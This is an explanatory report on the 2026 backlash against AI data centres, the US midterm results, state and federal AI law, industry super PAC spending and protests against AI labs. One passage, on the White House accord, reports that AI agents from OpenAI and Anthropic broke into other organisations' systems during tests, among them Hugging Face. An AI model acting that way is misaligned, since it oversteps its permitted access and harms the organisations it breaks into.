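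Even 6.5% is only a rough guide. The $800 billion includes spending outside the United States, while many of the cancelled projects belonged to developers outside the group of largest technology companies. Some of the cancelled projects would never have found a tenant or a power supply. Developers can also propose several sites when they intend to build on one, so the value of cancelled plans can exceed the investment anyone would have made.

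It is better to compare cancelled projects with other whole projects. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* counts about $3 trillion of American data centres due to start construction between 2026 and 2030. The cancellations equal about 9% of that. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), which uses satellite images to find where building has begun, estimates that the projects started in 2026 will cost about $1 trillion to build and equip. On these figures, developers cancelled about $1 of projects for every $4 they started.

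That ratio probably still exaggerates the loss, because many planned projects fail without any opposition. GlobalData's *Project Insight* (2026) puts 63% of the world's large data centre projects in the early stages of planning. In the Americas, builders had begun work on only $445 billion of a $1.6 trillion pipeline.

Construction itself has grown quickly. American spending on it reached $81.5 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to *Data Center Report* (Guckes and Bell, 2026). Cleanview found that developers started 8.4 gigawatts of capacity in the third quarter, 28% less than in the second but 55% more than a year earlier, and that October was the second-biggest month on record. Opposition may have contributed to the third-quarter dip, but one quarter is too little to tell.

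### Why people object

Most Americans now say they do not want a data centre near them. Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* (2026) reports that 71% opposed one in their area in a May 2026 Gallup survey, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. According to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), an August poll by Heatmap Pro and Embold Research found 75% opposed, whereas Americans had been roughly split a year earlier.

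Another national survey that August found 65% opposed. The ten-point gap between two polls in the same month shows how much wording and method matter, so small differences between pollsters mean little. In the second survey, majorities of Democrats (76%), independents (67%) and Republicans (52%) opposed a data centre in their community, according to *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), an article by the researchers who ran the survey.

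Opponents also explained their opposition in their own words. Damage to the environment came up in 28% of answers, effects on daily life such as noise in 15%, distrust of AI and its companies in 13%, and higher utility bills in 10%. This suggests that most opponents object to the data centres themselves more than to AI. Platformer disagrees, arguing that fear of losing work to AI has been a primary cause of the opposition.

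The disagreement matters because a company can make a building quieter or pay for its power lines, but neither would reassure someone who fears for their job. The survey is the better evidence, although people may find it easier to complain about noise than to explain a general unease about AI. One opponent in Conneaut, Ohio, simply did not want anyone to build on good farmland.

### Electricity bills and water

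The complaint about electricity bills is well founded in some regions. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions to make sure there will be enough power stations in future years. The auction price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the 2025–26 auction's cost, or about 63%, to existing and forecast demand from data centres. Utilities pass much of this on to households. Ohio, Virginia and Pennsylvania, where opposition is strong, are all in PJM.

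New demand can also make electricity cheaper. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that states where demand had grown faster in recent years tended to have smaller price rises. A utility has large fixed costs, and a big new customer helps to pay them. For example, a utility with fixed costs of $1 billion a year that sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours has to recover 10 cents on each. If a data centre buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours and serving it costs an extra $100 million a year, the figure falls to about 9.2 cents. If serving it costs an extra $400 million, the figure rises to about 11.7 cents, unless the data centre pays the extra itself.

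Some claims about bills have little support. Tom's Hardware says that one AI data centre in Virginia led to an irreversible 76% rise in residents' bills, but gives no source for the figure.

The complaint about water is weaker nationally, though it can be valid in particular places. American data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, according to another Berkeley Lab estimate. The country takes more than that from rivers, lakes and wells in two hours. The power stations that supplied the data centres used about 12 times as much as the centres did directly. Platformer also says that complaints about water have often been overstated.

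However, a town's water system is much smaller than the country's. Tom's Hardware describes a project whose use of 29 million gallons over 15 months went unnoticed until residents' water pressure dropped. That is about 64,000 gallons a day, roughly the use of 200 American households. Residents near Meta's site in Louisiana have complained of brown water since construction began, according to Michigan Public. The timing makes construction a plausible cause but does not prove it.

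Companies that generate their own electricity put less strain on the grid, but many use gas turbines, which can pollute nearby communities. Tom's Hardware reports that 59 turbines without permits at Elon Musk's Colossus 2 released thousands of tons of pollutants into mostly Black communities in Mississippi. Data Center Watch expects projects with their own power supplies to meet additional opposition.

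### The votes of 3 November 2026

At the midterm elections, voters in dozens of communities decided local measures on data centres, and nearly all chose restriction. The most widely quoted tally is 40 out of 41. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports this count, which covers ten states and includes 21 measures in Ohio. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (FOX 2 Detroit, 2026) gives a higher count from the consultancy Redbud, with 44 restrictive results against one.

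The published tallies range from 40 to 1 up to 44 to 1, probably because they draw on different lists. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) combined Ballotpedia's list with other lists, county election records and local reporting, and included advisory questions and zoning referendums as well as bans.

Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, counted 47 ballot measures on data centres for the year up to 13 November, 46 of them restrictive (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Voters had settled four by 11 August (Ballotpedia, 2026), which leaves at most 43 for November. In some places opponents won by defeating a measure that would have helped a developer, rather than by getting a restriction approved.

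Only some of these measures were bans. Ohio had 12 city charter amendments prohibiting hyperscale data centres, the largest kind, according to WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026). Ruddock reports that several passed with more than 70% of the vote. Edgewater, Florida, also wrote a ban into its charter.

Other places set conditions or delayed development. Perry, Ohio, will hold developers to their promises on jobs and tax revenue, and will limit size and noise if they receive tax relief. One Maine measure imposed a 180-day moratorium. Janesville's measure requires a public vote on large projects; it evidently passed, since only Harwood's went the other way.

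*The Washington Post*, in a comment reprinted in The Week's *Data centers*, argued that voters were "demanding better terms" rather than rejecting data centres. That describes Perry well but Ohio as a whole poorly, since bans made up more than half of the state's measures.

Two other cities had held similar votes earlier in the year. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted by 2,710 to 1,371 to require public approval for large tax-funded development districts, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026). In June, early results pointed to an easy win for a permanent ban on data centres in Monterey Park, California, according to Baustin's *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (2026).

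Ballotpedia listed four more measures for December. Clarksville, Arkansas, scheduled two for 1 December, on bonds of up to $50 billion for equipment and up to $5 billion for land. Both concern financing and do not directly decide whether anyone builds the data centre. Hollis, Maine, scheduled a moratorium vote for 8 December, and the fourth measure is in North Dakota.

### Statewide pauses

A developer refused by one town can try another, unless the state has paused new data centres. Legislators in 14 states proposed moratoria in early 2026, and Data Center Watch reports that Maine came within one House vote of being the first to adopt one. Hannah Pingree, who won Maine's governor's race in November, has called for a pause.

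On 21 September, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, told the state's environmental regulator to halt data centre permits. He then lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who wants a moratorium to stay in place until Texas has new laws covering property rights, air, water and power. Legislators could pass these laws in a session that runs to the middle of 2027. New York's lawmakers passed a one-year ban on permits in June, according to Industrial Info Resources (2026). Heatmap lists both New York and Texas as states where a moratorium has stalled projects.

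*How Data Centers Can Survive Future Elections* (Rosado, 2026) reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Ohio have also pledged moratoria. Cleanview counts nine states where a governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. These states account for 41% of planned US data centre capacity. Goldman Sachs, quoted by Stanciuc, puts the share in states likely to restrict data centres at about 45%.

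Neither figure is a forecast of lost capacity. A governor's promise may need the legislature's agreement, and a pause can end with new rules that let most projects go ahead. Cleanview expects the pledges to affect mainly projects that have not started, rather than the 58 gigawatts already under construction. For comparison, operating American data centres have a capacity of 65 gigawatts.

### What the companies have offered

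Two days after the vote, OpenAI called for new rules and published commitments to communities. It promised to cover all electricity and infrastructure costs at data centres it owns and operates, to involve residents earlier, and to make local agreements. It will also mostly stop asking public officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI wants to build more AI data centers*.

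The words "owns and operates" may exclude many of the sites OpenAI uses, because other companies build and run them. Related Digital, for instance, is developing the campus in Saline for Oracle and OpenAI. Paying for a site's electricity and power lines also does not compensate neighbours if the site's demand raises power prices across the region, as has happened in PJM.

At a conference on 16 November, Altman said he sympathised with people who did not want a data centre in their community, and that the way companies built them and dealt with residents was not working. But he expected construction to continue, saying "we have a giant country. We have a lot of space," according to an AFP report in The Standard. He also said people saw data centres as a physical form of something broader, which is closer to Platformer's explanation of the opposition than to the survey's.

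Other companies have made more specific offers. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, signed a legally binding 20-year agreement with Lancaster, Pennsylvania, to cap its water use. Microsoft promised to cover its electricity costs and replenish more water than it uses. Google is paying Cedar Rapids, Iowa, $400,000 a year for 15 years to compensate for noise and land use, but the $6 million total is very little beside the billions that large data centres cost. In Pennsylvania, opponents have halted or delayed more than a quarter of the more than 90 planned projects, and one resident said developers had offered households $10,000 each to support a data centre, according to UA.News' *Over a quarter of Pennsylvania data center projects halted or delayed*.

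Shortly after the election, Infrastructure for America, an industry group whose members include Compass, Digital Realty, QTS and Vantage, published a "Good Actor Pledge" on electricity costs, water, transparency and local jobs. A pledge is easier to abandon than Lancaster's contract, which the city can enforce. Residents have reason to prefer the contract, because they lose most of their power to stop a data centre once it is running.

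### How investors reacted

Dan Ives, a technology analyst known for his optimism about the industry, estimated after the vote that 10% of the 800 to 1,000 new data centres planned in the United States, or 80 to 100 projects, "will not happen". This was a personal estimate, made before anyone knew which of the promised pauses would become law. The effect on computing capacity would also depend on the size of those projects and whether their developers built elsewhere.

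Shares in AI companies fell sharply after the election. FOX 2 Detroit called it a multi-trillion-dollar sell-off driven by fear of a slowdown in data centre construction. But investors also learned that night that the Democrats had won Congress and that legislators were promising much tougher oversight of the whole industry, including AI models. The fall reflects all of these expectations, so it does not measure the cost of local opposition. Construction had also slowed in the quarter before the vote, for reasons that may have had little to do with politics.

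### Moved or lost

A cancelled project reduces total computing power only if the company cannot build the same capacity elsewhere in time. Developers have often found another site or changed the design. Tract did so in Arizona, and DC Blox withdrew a $500 million plan in Henrico County, Virginia, in November 2024, then proposed a smaller building three months later on the same site, farther from houses.

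Shortages of equipment also limit how much computing power opponents can take away. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate warned that as many as half of the data centres due to open worldwide that year could be late, partly because of limited power and scarce grid equipment, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). A contractor quoted by Construction Dive (2026) called electrical equipment the biggest bottleneck, with waits that often exceed 40 weeks. Suppose a company has approval for 12 sites but can get equipment for only eight. It can still build eight if opponents stop three of the sites, and stopping six reduces the number it builds by only two.

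So far, local opposition has probably changed where companies build and what they pay much more than it has reduced how much they build. Developers are starting far more capacity than a year ago, and they say they are waiting for equipment. Statewide pauses could change this, because they would remove many sites at once, including some of the best connected to power. Even a company that finds another site loses time. Construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, and AI chips that sit unused lose value as newer ones arrive.

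Companies can also build abroad. North America's share of the power capacity proposed for giant data centres fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026, while the share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026). The shift may reflect developers leaving difficult American sites, or just a boom in gigawatt-scale plans overseas. Days after the midterms, Donald Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad. If he did so while several large states kept their pauses in force, companies would have fewer places to build, and local refusals would be more likely to reduce how much is built overall.

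## Public opinion, the 2026 US elections and AI law

Residents can object to a data centre through their local council, but people who dislike AI itself have no comparable body to complain to, so their main formal power is the vote. At the midterm elections on 3 November 2026, 56% of voters told NBC News that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The Democrats, many of whom had campaigned against the industry, won both houses. California and New York had already passed laws on the most capable AI models. Public anger influenced those laws less than it influenced the proposals that followed the election.

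### How opinion of AI has moved

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in August 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, then changed little and was 50% in June 2025.

Other polls suggest that opinion has become more negative since then. YouGov found that negative views of AI rose from 34% to just over 50% in the three years to May 2026, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026). In an Economist/YouGov poll that month, more than 70% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, including 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans.

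Poll results on AI can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and Bentley University, 31% of Americans said AI does more harm than good, down from 40% in 2023, while 57% said it does equal amounts of each. In NBC's exit poll on election day in 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Opinion probably worsened between the two polls, but the difference between 31% and two-thirds doesn't measure by how much, because Gallup asked about AI's effects today and NBC asked about its future effects.

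AI experts are far more hopeful about AI than the public. In 2024 Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts, mainly authors and speakers at AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The gap was even wider on whether AI would improve how people do their jobs (73% against 23%). Many of these experts earn their living from AI, which gives them a reason to view it favourably. But more than half of both groups worried that the government would do too little to regulate AI rather than too much.

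Americans are also more negative about AI than people in most other countries. In a 2024 Ipsos survey published in Stanford University's annual AI Index, 83% of respondents in China and 80% in Indonesia said products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. The international figure rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to Axios. Ipsos surveys people online, so in poorer countries it mostly reaches educated people in cities. But Pew, which used telephone and face-to-face interviews in many countries, also found large differences in 2025. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

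Americans are using AI more but liking it less. Pew found that the share of adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in mid-2023 to 34% in early 2025. According to Gallup, the share of employees who used AI at work at least a few times a year rose from 21% to 45% between 2023 and the autumn of 2025. The contrast between use and opinion is clearest among young people. About half of Americans aged 14 to 29 used AI every week in Gallup's 2026 survey, but only 18% felt hopeful about it, down from 27% a year earlier.

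Some of this use is reluctant. An employee may use AI because a manager expects it, and a student because classmates do, much as students stayed on TikTok while wishing it did not exist. Rising use is therefore weak evidence that people accept what the AI companies are doing. The companies still earn revenue from it, since subscribers pay the same price even if they resent the product.

### Salience: 56% or 3%

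An issue's salience is how much it weighs in people's votes, as distinct from what they tell pollsters about it. Estimates for AI in 2026 varied widely. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in the NBC exit poll called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% a "major" factor. Yet in an NBC poll in October, only 3% of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. A Marquette University poll in Wisconsin found strong opposition to data centres, but the issue ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal.

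These results are compatible because the October question allowed only one answer, while the exit poll let people call any number of issues crucial. Someone who cared most about prices could still say that data centres were a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found, in its own exit polling, that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial one.

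The categories also overlap. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out that voters dislike data centres mainly because they fear higher electricity bills, so some who named the cost of living may have been thinking partly of data centres. *Reason* is a libertarian magazine that supports building data centres, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate their unpopularity. But it also reports that campaign staff in both parties told the *New York Post* that attacks on data centres were working poorly, and that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. *Reason* suggests this was because Republicans had turned against data centres too. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to campaign on the issue, which would make it look less effective than it was.

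These figures reveal little about which candidates won because of AI, as the Texas governor's race shows. The Democrat, Gina Hinojosa, beat the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, by 52.8% to 45.7%. Abbott would have won if about 3.6% of all voters had chosen him instead of her. If Texans resembled the voters in NBC's October poll, the 3% who put data centres first could not have decided the race, even if all of them had switched sides over the issue. But if 56% of Texans considered AI and data centres crucial or major issues, a switch by about one in 16 of them would have been enough to decide it. Neither poll included a question about how people would have voted if nobody had been building data centres.

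### Which offices changed hands

News reports disagree about how many governorships the Democrats took from Republicans. The Free Press Journal names two, Texas and Georgia. The Rio Times' *Democrats Flip Four State Governorships* adds Ohio and Iowa, but it was published on election night, before Nevada had reported any results. Nevada brings the total to five, which matches the count for 5 November in *Map shows Democratic governors' dramatic surge amid GOP wipeout* (Gooding, 2026). Gooding also wrongly lists Kansas as a possible sixth, though its governor was already a Democrat. A Democrat was leading in Alaska, which did have a Republican governor.

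Democrats had gained 44 House seats and nine Senate seats by 19 November, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026). They will hold 56 of the 100 seats in the new Senate.

The new governors of Texas, Georgia and Ohio, who have promised to pause new data centres, all took a tougher line on regulation than their Republican opponents, according to *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026). The issue was most prominent in Texas. Governor Abbott had said in 2025 that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", then stopped new permits for data centres weeks before the election. The campaign group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some, and his challenger, Hinojosa, called it a pause "in name only". She won although Abbott outspent her nearly eight to one, according to *Democrats make historic gains in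 US governor races* (Cyprus Mail, 2026).

Ohio's Senate race provides better evidence that the issue lost a candidate votes. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, defeated the Republican senator Jon Husted, who had recruited data centres and given them tax breaks as lieutenant governor. Newton writes that Brown called him "the face of data centers". Earlier in the year, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee had described data centres as an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck". The committee wanted Husted to win, so its warning is more convincing than the claims environmental groups made after the result.

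### Other explanations for the result

Democrats would probably have won the midterms even if AI had not been an issue. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and Donald Trump's approval stood at 38% in an early exit poll by CBS News (2026). A later CBS News (2026) analysis, *CBS News exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections*, called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". Most voters said that his tariffs had hurt the economy and that attacking Iran had been the wrong decision. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that NBC's exit poll also found voters most concerned about the economy. The exit polls give little support to the view of Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute, who told Reuters that the vote looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

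The results of individual races also had local causes. In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms, a former mayor of Atlanta, beat a billionaire healthcare executive whom she accused of profiting from people's pain. In Ohio, the Republican candidate for governor ran a widely criticised advertisement featuring his opponent's estranged mother.

Democrats also won where AI was a less central issue. In Iowa, where a high cancer rate was a major campaign topic, Rob Sand won the governorship by about 11 points on the election-night count, a larger lead than the Democrats had in Texas, Georgia or Ohio. Sand already held statewide office, so the comparison is rough. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Democrats won nearly every statewide race in Texas. Voters are unlikely to have replaced so many officials over data centres alone.

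Public hostility may have had more influence on what candidates promised than on who won. Abbott and Ken Paxton, the Republican who lost the Texas Senate race, had both turned against data centres before the vote. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, backed a moratorium and also lost. When both parties' candidates promise restrictions, the industry faces a less friendly government whoever wins. Politicians can change their position because they fear losing votes, even if few people would have voted on the issue.

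### Money for and against regulation

Two networks of super PACs (committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates) fought over AI policy. Leading the Future, which wants light national regulation, drew much of its money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife. Public First, which wants stricter rules, received money from Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei.

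According to NDTV Profit, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First, by its own count, spent more than $63 million. Of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed, 41 had won when the count was published, with two races undecided. Its candidate later lost one of those two, the Mississippi Senate race, to the Democrat. Of the 17 candidates that Public First backed, 10 won. These win rates are a poor measure of influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats and would have won anyway.

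The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written the state's law on advanced AI models. When he ran in a Democratic primary for Congress, Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost in June, but not for lack of money, which weakens the apparent lesson that the industry can defeat politicians who regulate AI. NDTV Profit reports that his defeat mobilised advocates of AI safety. Brockman later dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected.

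The networks then largely stayed out of close general-election races. Those races received only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's analysis of official records. Leading the Future still had $34 million shortly before the vote. The Intercept attributes the retreat to the public mood, but Leading the Future said that money has more effect in primaries, where it can make a candidate better known and influence their views on AI, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Both explanations could be right, since a network whose industry donors are unpopular has good reason to avoid public attention.

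Leading the Future's largest late gamble was on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. Its Republican arm and an allied committee together spent $4.8 million supporting her, but she lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, citing *Wired*, reports that the network lost most of its competitive races. In Florida it spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who was elected governor but came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed.

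Both sums were small compared with what individual technology billionaires gave. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, about half of it to support Republicans in Texas. The money was not enough to elect those candidates in a year when voters were moving strongly against their party, though this does not show that spending has no effect. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to be more afraid of angry voters than of the industry's spending. However, Leading the Future has an easier task than its opponents because it mainly wants to stop or weaken legislation rather than pass it.

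### What the rules restrict

Most AI rules in the United States leave companies free to train and release whatever models they like. The table lists measures that are in force or signed separately from those that are only proposed.

| Measure | Training | Release | Disclosure and auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | No limit | No limit | Companies publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
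| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | No limit | No limit | Similar, with incident reports due within 72 hours |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No limit | No limit | Internal controls and an outside auditor, all voluntary |
| FTC inquiry, confirmed September 2026 | None so far | None so far | The agency can demand documents |
| National data centre moratorium, proposed | Indirect, through computing power | No limit | None |
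| Pause in advanced AI development, proposed | Temporary halt | Details not settled | Details not settled |

In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers, before training a large model, to have a way to shut it down, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Polls had generally shown that most Californians favoured regulation, but few were likely to vote against him over the veto.

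In 2025 Scott Wiener, the state senator behind that bill, introduced SB 53, which mainly required companies to disclose what they were doing. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it that September. Leading labs already published the kind of safety policies it requires, so it imposed little new work on them, although it made false statements about those policies punishable. Companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Company support and the removal of the parts that companies had fought best explain why this version succeeded.

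New York's law took a similar course. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, then signed it that December. OpenAI and Anthropic had both expressed support by then. Illinois has since added outside audits to this approach.

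The backlash over data centres cannot explain the California and New York laws, because it had barely begun when the two governors signed them. *Reason* describes data centres as practically a non-issue as late as 2025. Broader public concern about AI probably made it easier for legislators to vote for the bills, but the companies had considerable influence over their content.

### The fight over federal pre-emption

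Many AI companies and investors would rather have one national rule than 50 state ones, and some have wanted Congress to block state laws before it passes anything to replace them. In May 2025, the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a large tax bill. State attorneys general, child safety groups and several Republican governors objected. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on 1 July.

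Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's took effect on schedule. Supporters of pre-emption turned to the elections. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry's super PACs as trying to block state rules and punish legislators who pushed for them.

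Tobacco and food companies both won this kind of pre-emption by accepting a mild national rule in return, as earlier sections described. AI companies could seek a similar bargain, but the midterms have weakened their position. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Republicans could not pass pre-emption alone even before they lost their majority. They will now need at least 16 Democrats, who are likely to ask for more than disclosure in exchange for overriding the states.

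Opposition to pre-emption is the clearest case so far of politicians protecting rules on AI models because they feared voters. Public hostility was one cause, and another was that state officials of both parties wanted to keep their own powers.

### The White House accord and the FTC inquiry

On 29 September 2026, five weeks before the election, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Companies can keep training and releasing models during the audits.

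Two weeks earlier, Axios had reported that Trump thought a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. Safety incidents best explain why he changed course so quickly. Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and several company leaders had begun calling for a slower pace. The approaching election gave Trump another reason to appear to be acting. The accord probably demands so little because the companies wanted it that way.

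The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI labs, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. The commission can require companies to hand over documents and can sue them for deceiving or unfairly harming consumers, but it has no general power to license AI models or limit their size. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the best-known break-in, at the AI company Hugging Face, so that disclosure cannot have caused it. Public unease may have encouraged the commission to act, but it has not given its reasons.

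### Proposals since the election

On 11 November, Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for a national moratorium on data centres. He included it in a list of things he said Senate Republicans should do before losing their majority, along with suspending the petrol tax and funding rural hospitals. Hawley had criticised the industry for years, and in February he co-sponsored the GRID Act, which would require data centres to have their own source of power (Newsweek, *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026).

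Hawley's spokesperson told the *Washington Examiner* that the moratorium would last until Congress guaranteed that data centres would not raise people's electricity bills, in a report reproduced on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page. An AI company could satisfy that condition by paying more for power, without changing its models. Public pressure is by far the best explanation for the timing of Hawley's proposal, since he made it eight days after his party's defeat.

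Some Democrats want a pause to last until Congress regulates AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill of this kind in March. On 17 November, leading and newly elected House Democrats renewed the call for a national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). UA.News' *Sanders calls for US moratorium on data centers* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona went further, asking for a pause in the development of advanced AI and a ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Of these proposals, only hers would directly restrict training.

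Other bills are narrower. On 11 November, Representative Maxine Dexter of Oregon introduced a bill to keep data centres off public land, where the Trump administration has encouraged building them, partly to get round state and local opposition. Some Senate Republicans have promoted a Ratepayer Protection Act, supposedly to make large data centres cover their own electricity costs. Critics object that it requires state regulators only to consider such rules, not to adopt them, according to American Journal News, which is sympathetic to the Democrats.

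Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI policy newsletter *Transformer*, has predicted that Congress will pass a law on the most capable models in early 2027, and thinks Trump might sign it. Newton is less confident and warns that Congress could repeat the mistakes it made with social media.

The Senate rules that obstruct pre-emption also protect the companies from tougher laws. If all 56 Democrats in the new Senate supported a bill to regulate AI models, they would still need four Republicans to bring it to a vote. Trump could then veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. Hawley's support gives the moratorium one Republican vote, but his condition is about electricity prices, and he has not said he would back a pause in training.

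## Protests, boycotts and staff pressure on the AI labs

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, and OpenAI scrapped a release, although no American law limited the training of AI models that year. The pauses mostly followed failures in the labs' own tests. In the same months, protesters marched on the labs' offices, customers cancelled ChatGPT subscriptions and employees signed open letters. This pressure had a clearer influence on the wording of a military contract and on how long one old model stayed available than on the pauses.

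### Marches, hunger strikes and blocked doors

PauseAI, a network of local groups founded by the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma in 2023, wants a temporary halt to the development of the most advanced models. It forbids illegal protest. According to PauseAI's account in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter set up Stop AI in 2024 because they wanted to protest illegally. In February 2025 police arrested three Stop AI protesters who had blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. That September Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside a lab's offices and another activist, Michael Trazzi, fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind in London, but the labs made no concessions to them.

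The largest British protest was in London on 28 February 2026, when marchers passed the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies with legal power over how AI develops. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the crowd at about 300 at its peak, while Pull the Plug claimed 500 over the whole day. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported that the marchers wanted the chief executives of leading AI companies to support a pause publicly, and that hundreds marched again in November.

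American turnouts were similar. More than 200 people joined a march that Trazzi organised in San Francisco in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. On 14 November about 150 gathered outside OpenAI, one of some 20 rallies his group had announced worldwide (AFP report in enikos.gr, *«Stop The AI Race»*). The 1977 march on the French reactor at Creys-Malville was more than 100 times the size of February's AI protest in London, and it did not stop the reactor either.

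Blocking an office door for a morning also does little to slow AI development, because it delays some meetings while training continues in data centres hundreds of miles away. Trazzi told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that a one-day protest puts no real pressure on a company, and that people have to come back every day and be annoying. By November his group was asking the American and Chinese governments for a treaty banning AI that surpasses human abilities. One of the demonstrators, a former software engineer, explained to AFP that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI gains a lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does.

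People disagree about whether a bigger movement would help. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, expects a broad coalition to end up promoting unworkable proposals. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks experts underestimate the public, though she doubts that such different groups could agree on a single goal. The London march suggests a coalition is possible, since its supporters included a group organising demonstrations against data centres that weekend.

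Even the modest demand of the February march has gone largely unmet. Several chief executives said in September that AI development should slow down, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had started that discussion, wrote in November that pausing development was "both infeasible and undesirable".

### The Pentagon dispute and the ChatGPT boycott

The protest that affected the labs' customers was about military use of AI. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded permission to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security. Hours later OpenAI announced an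 agreement to provide AI for the Pentagon's classified systems.

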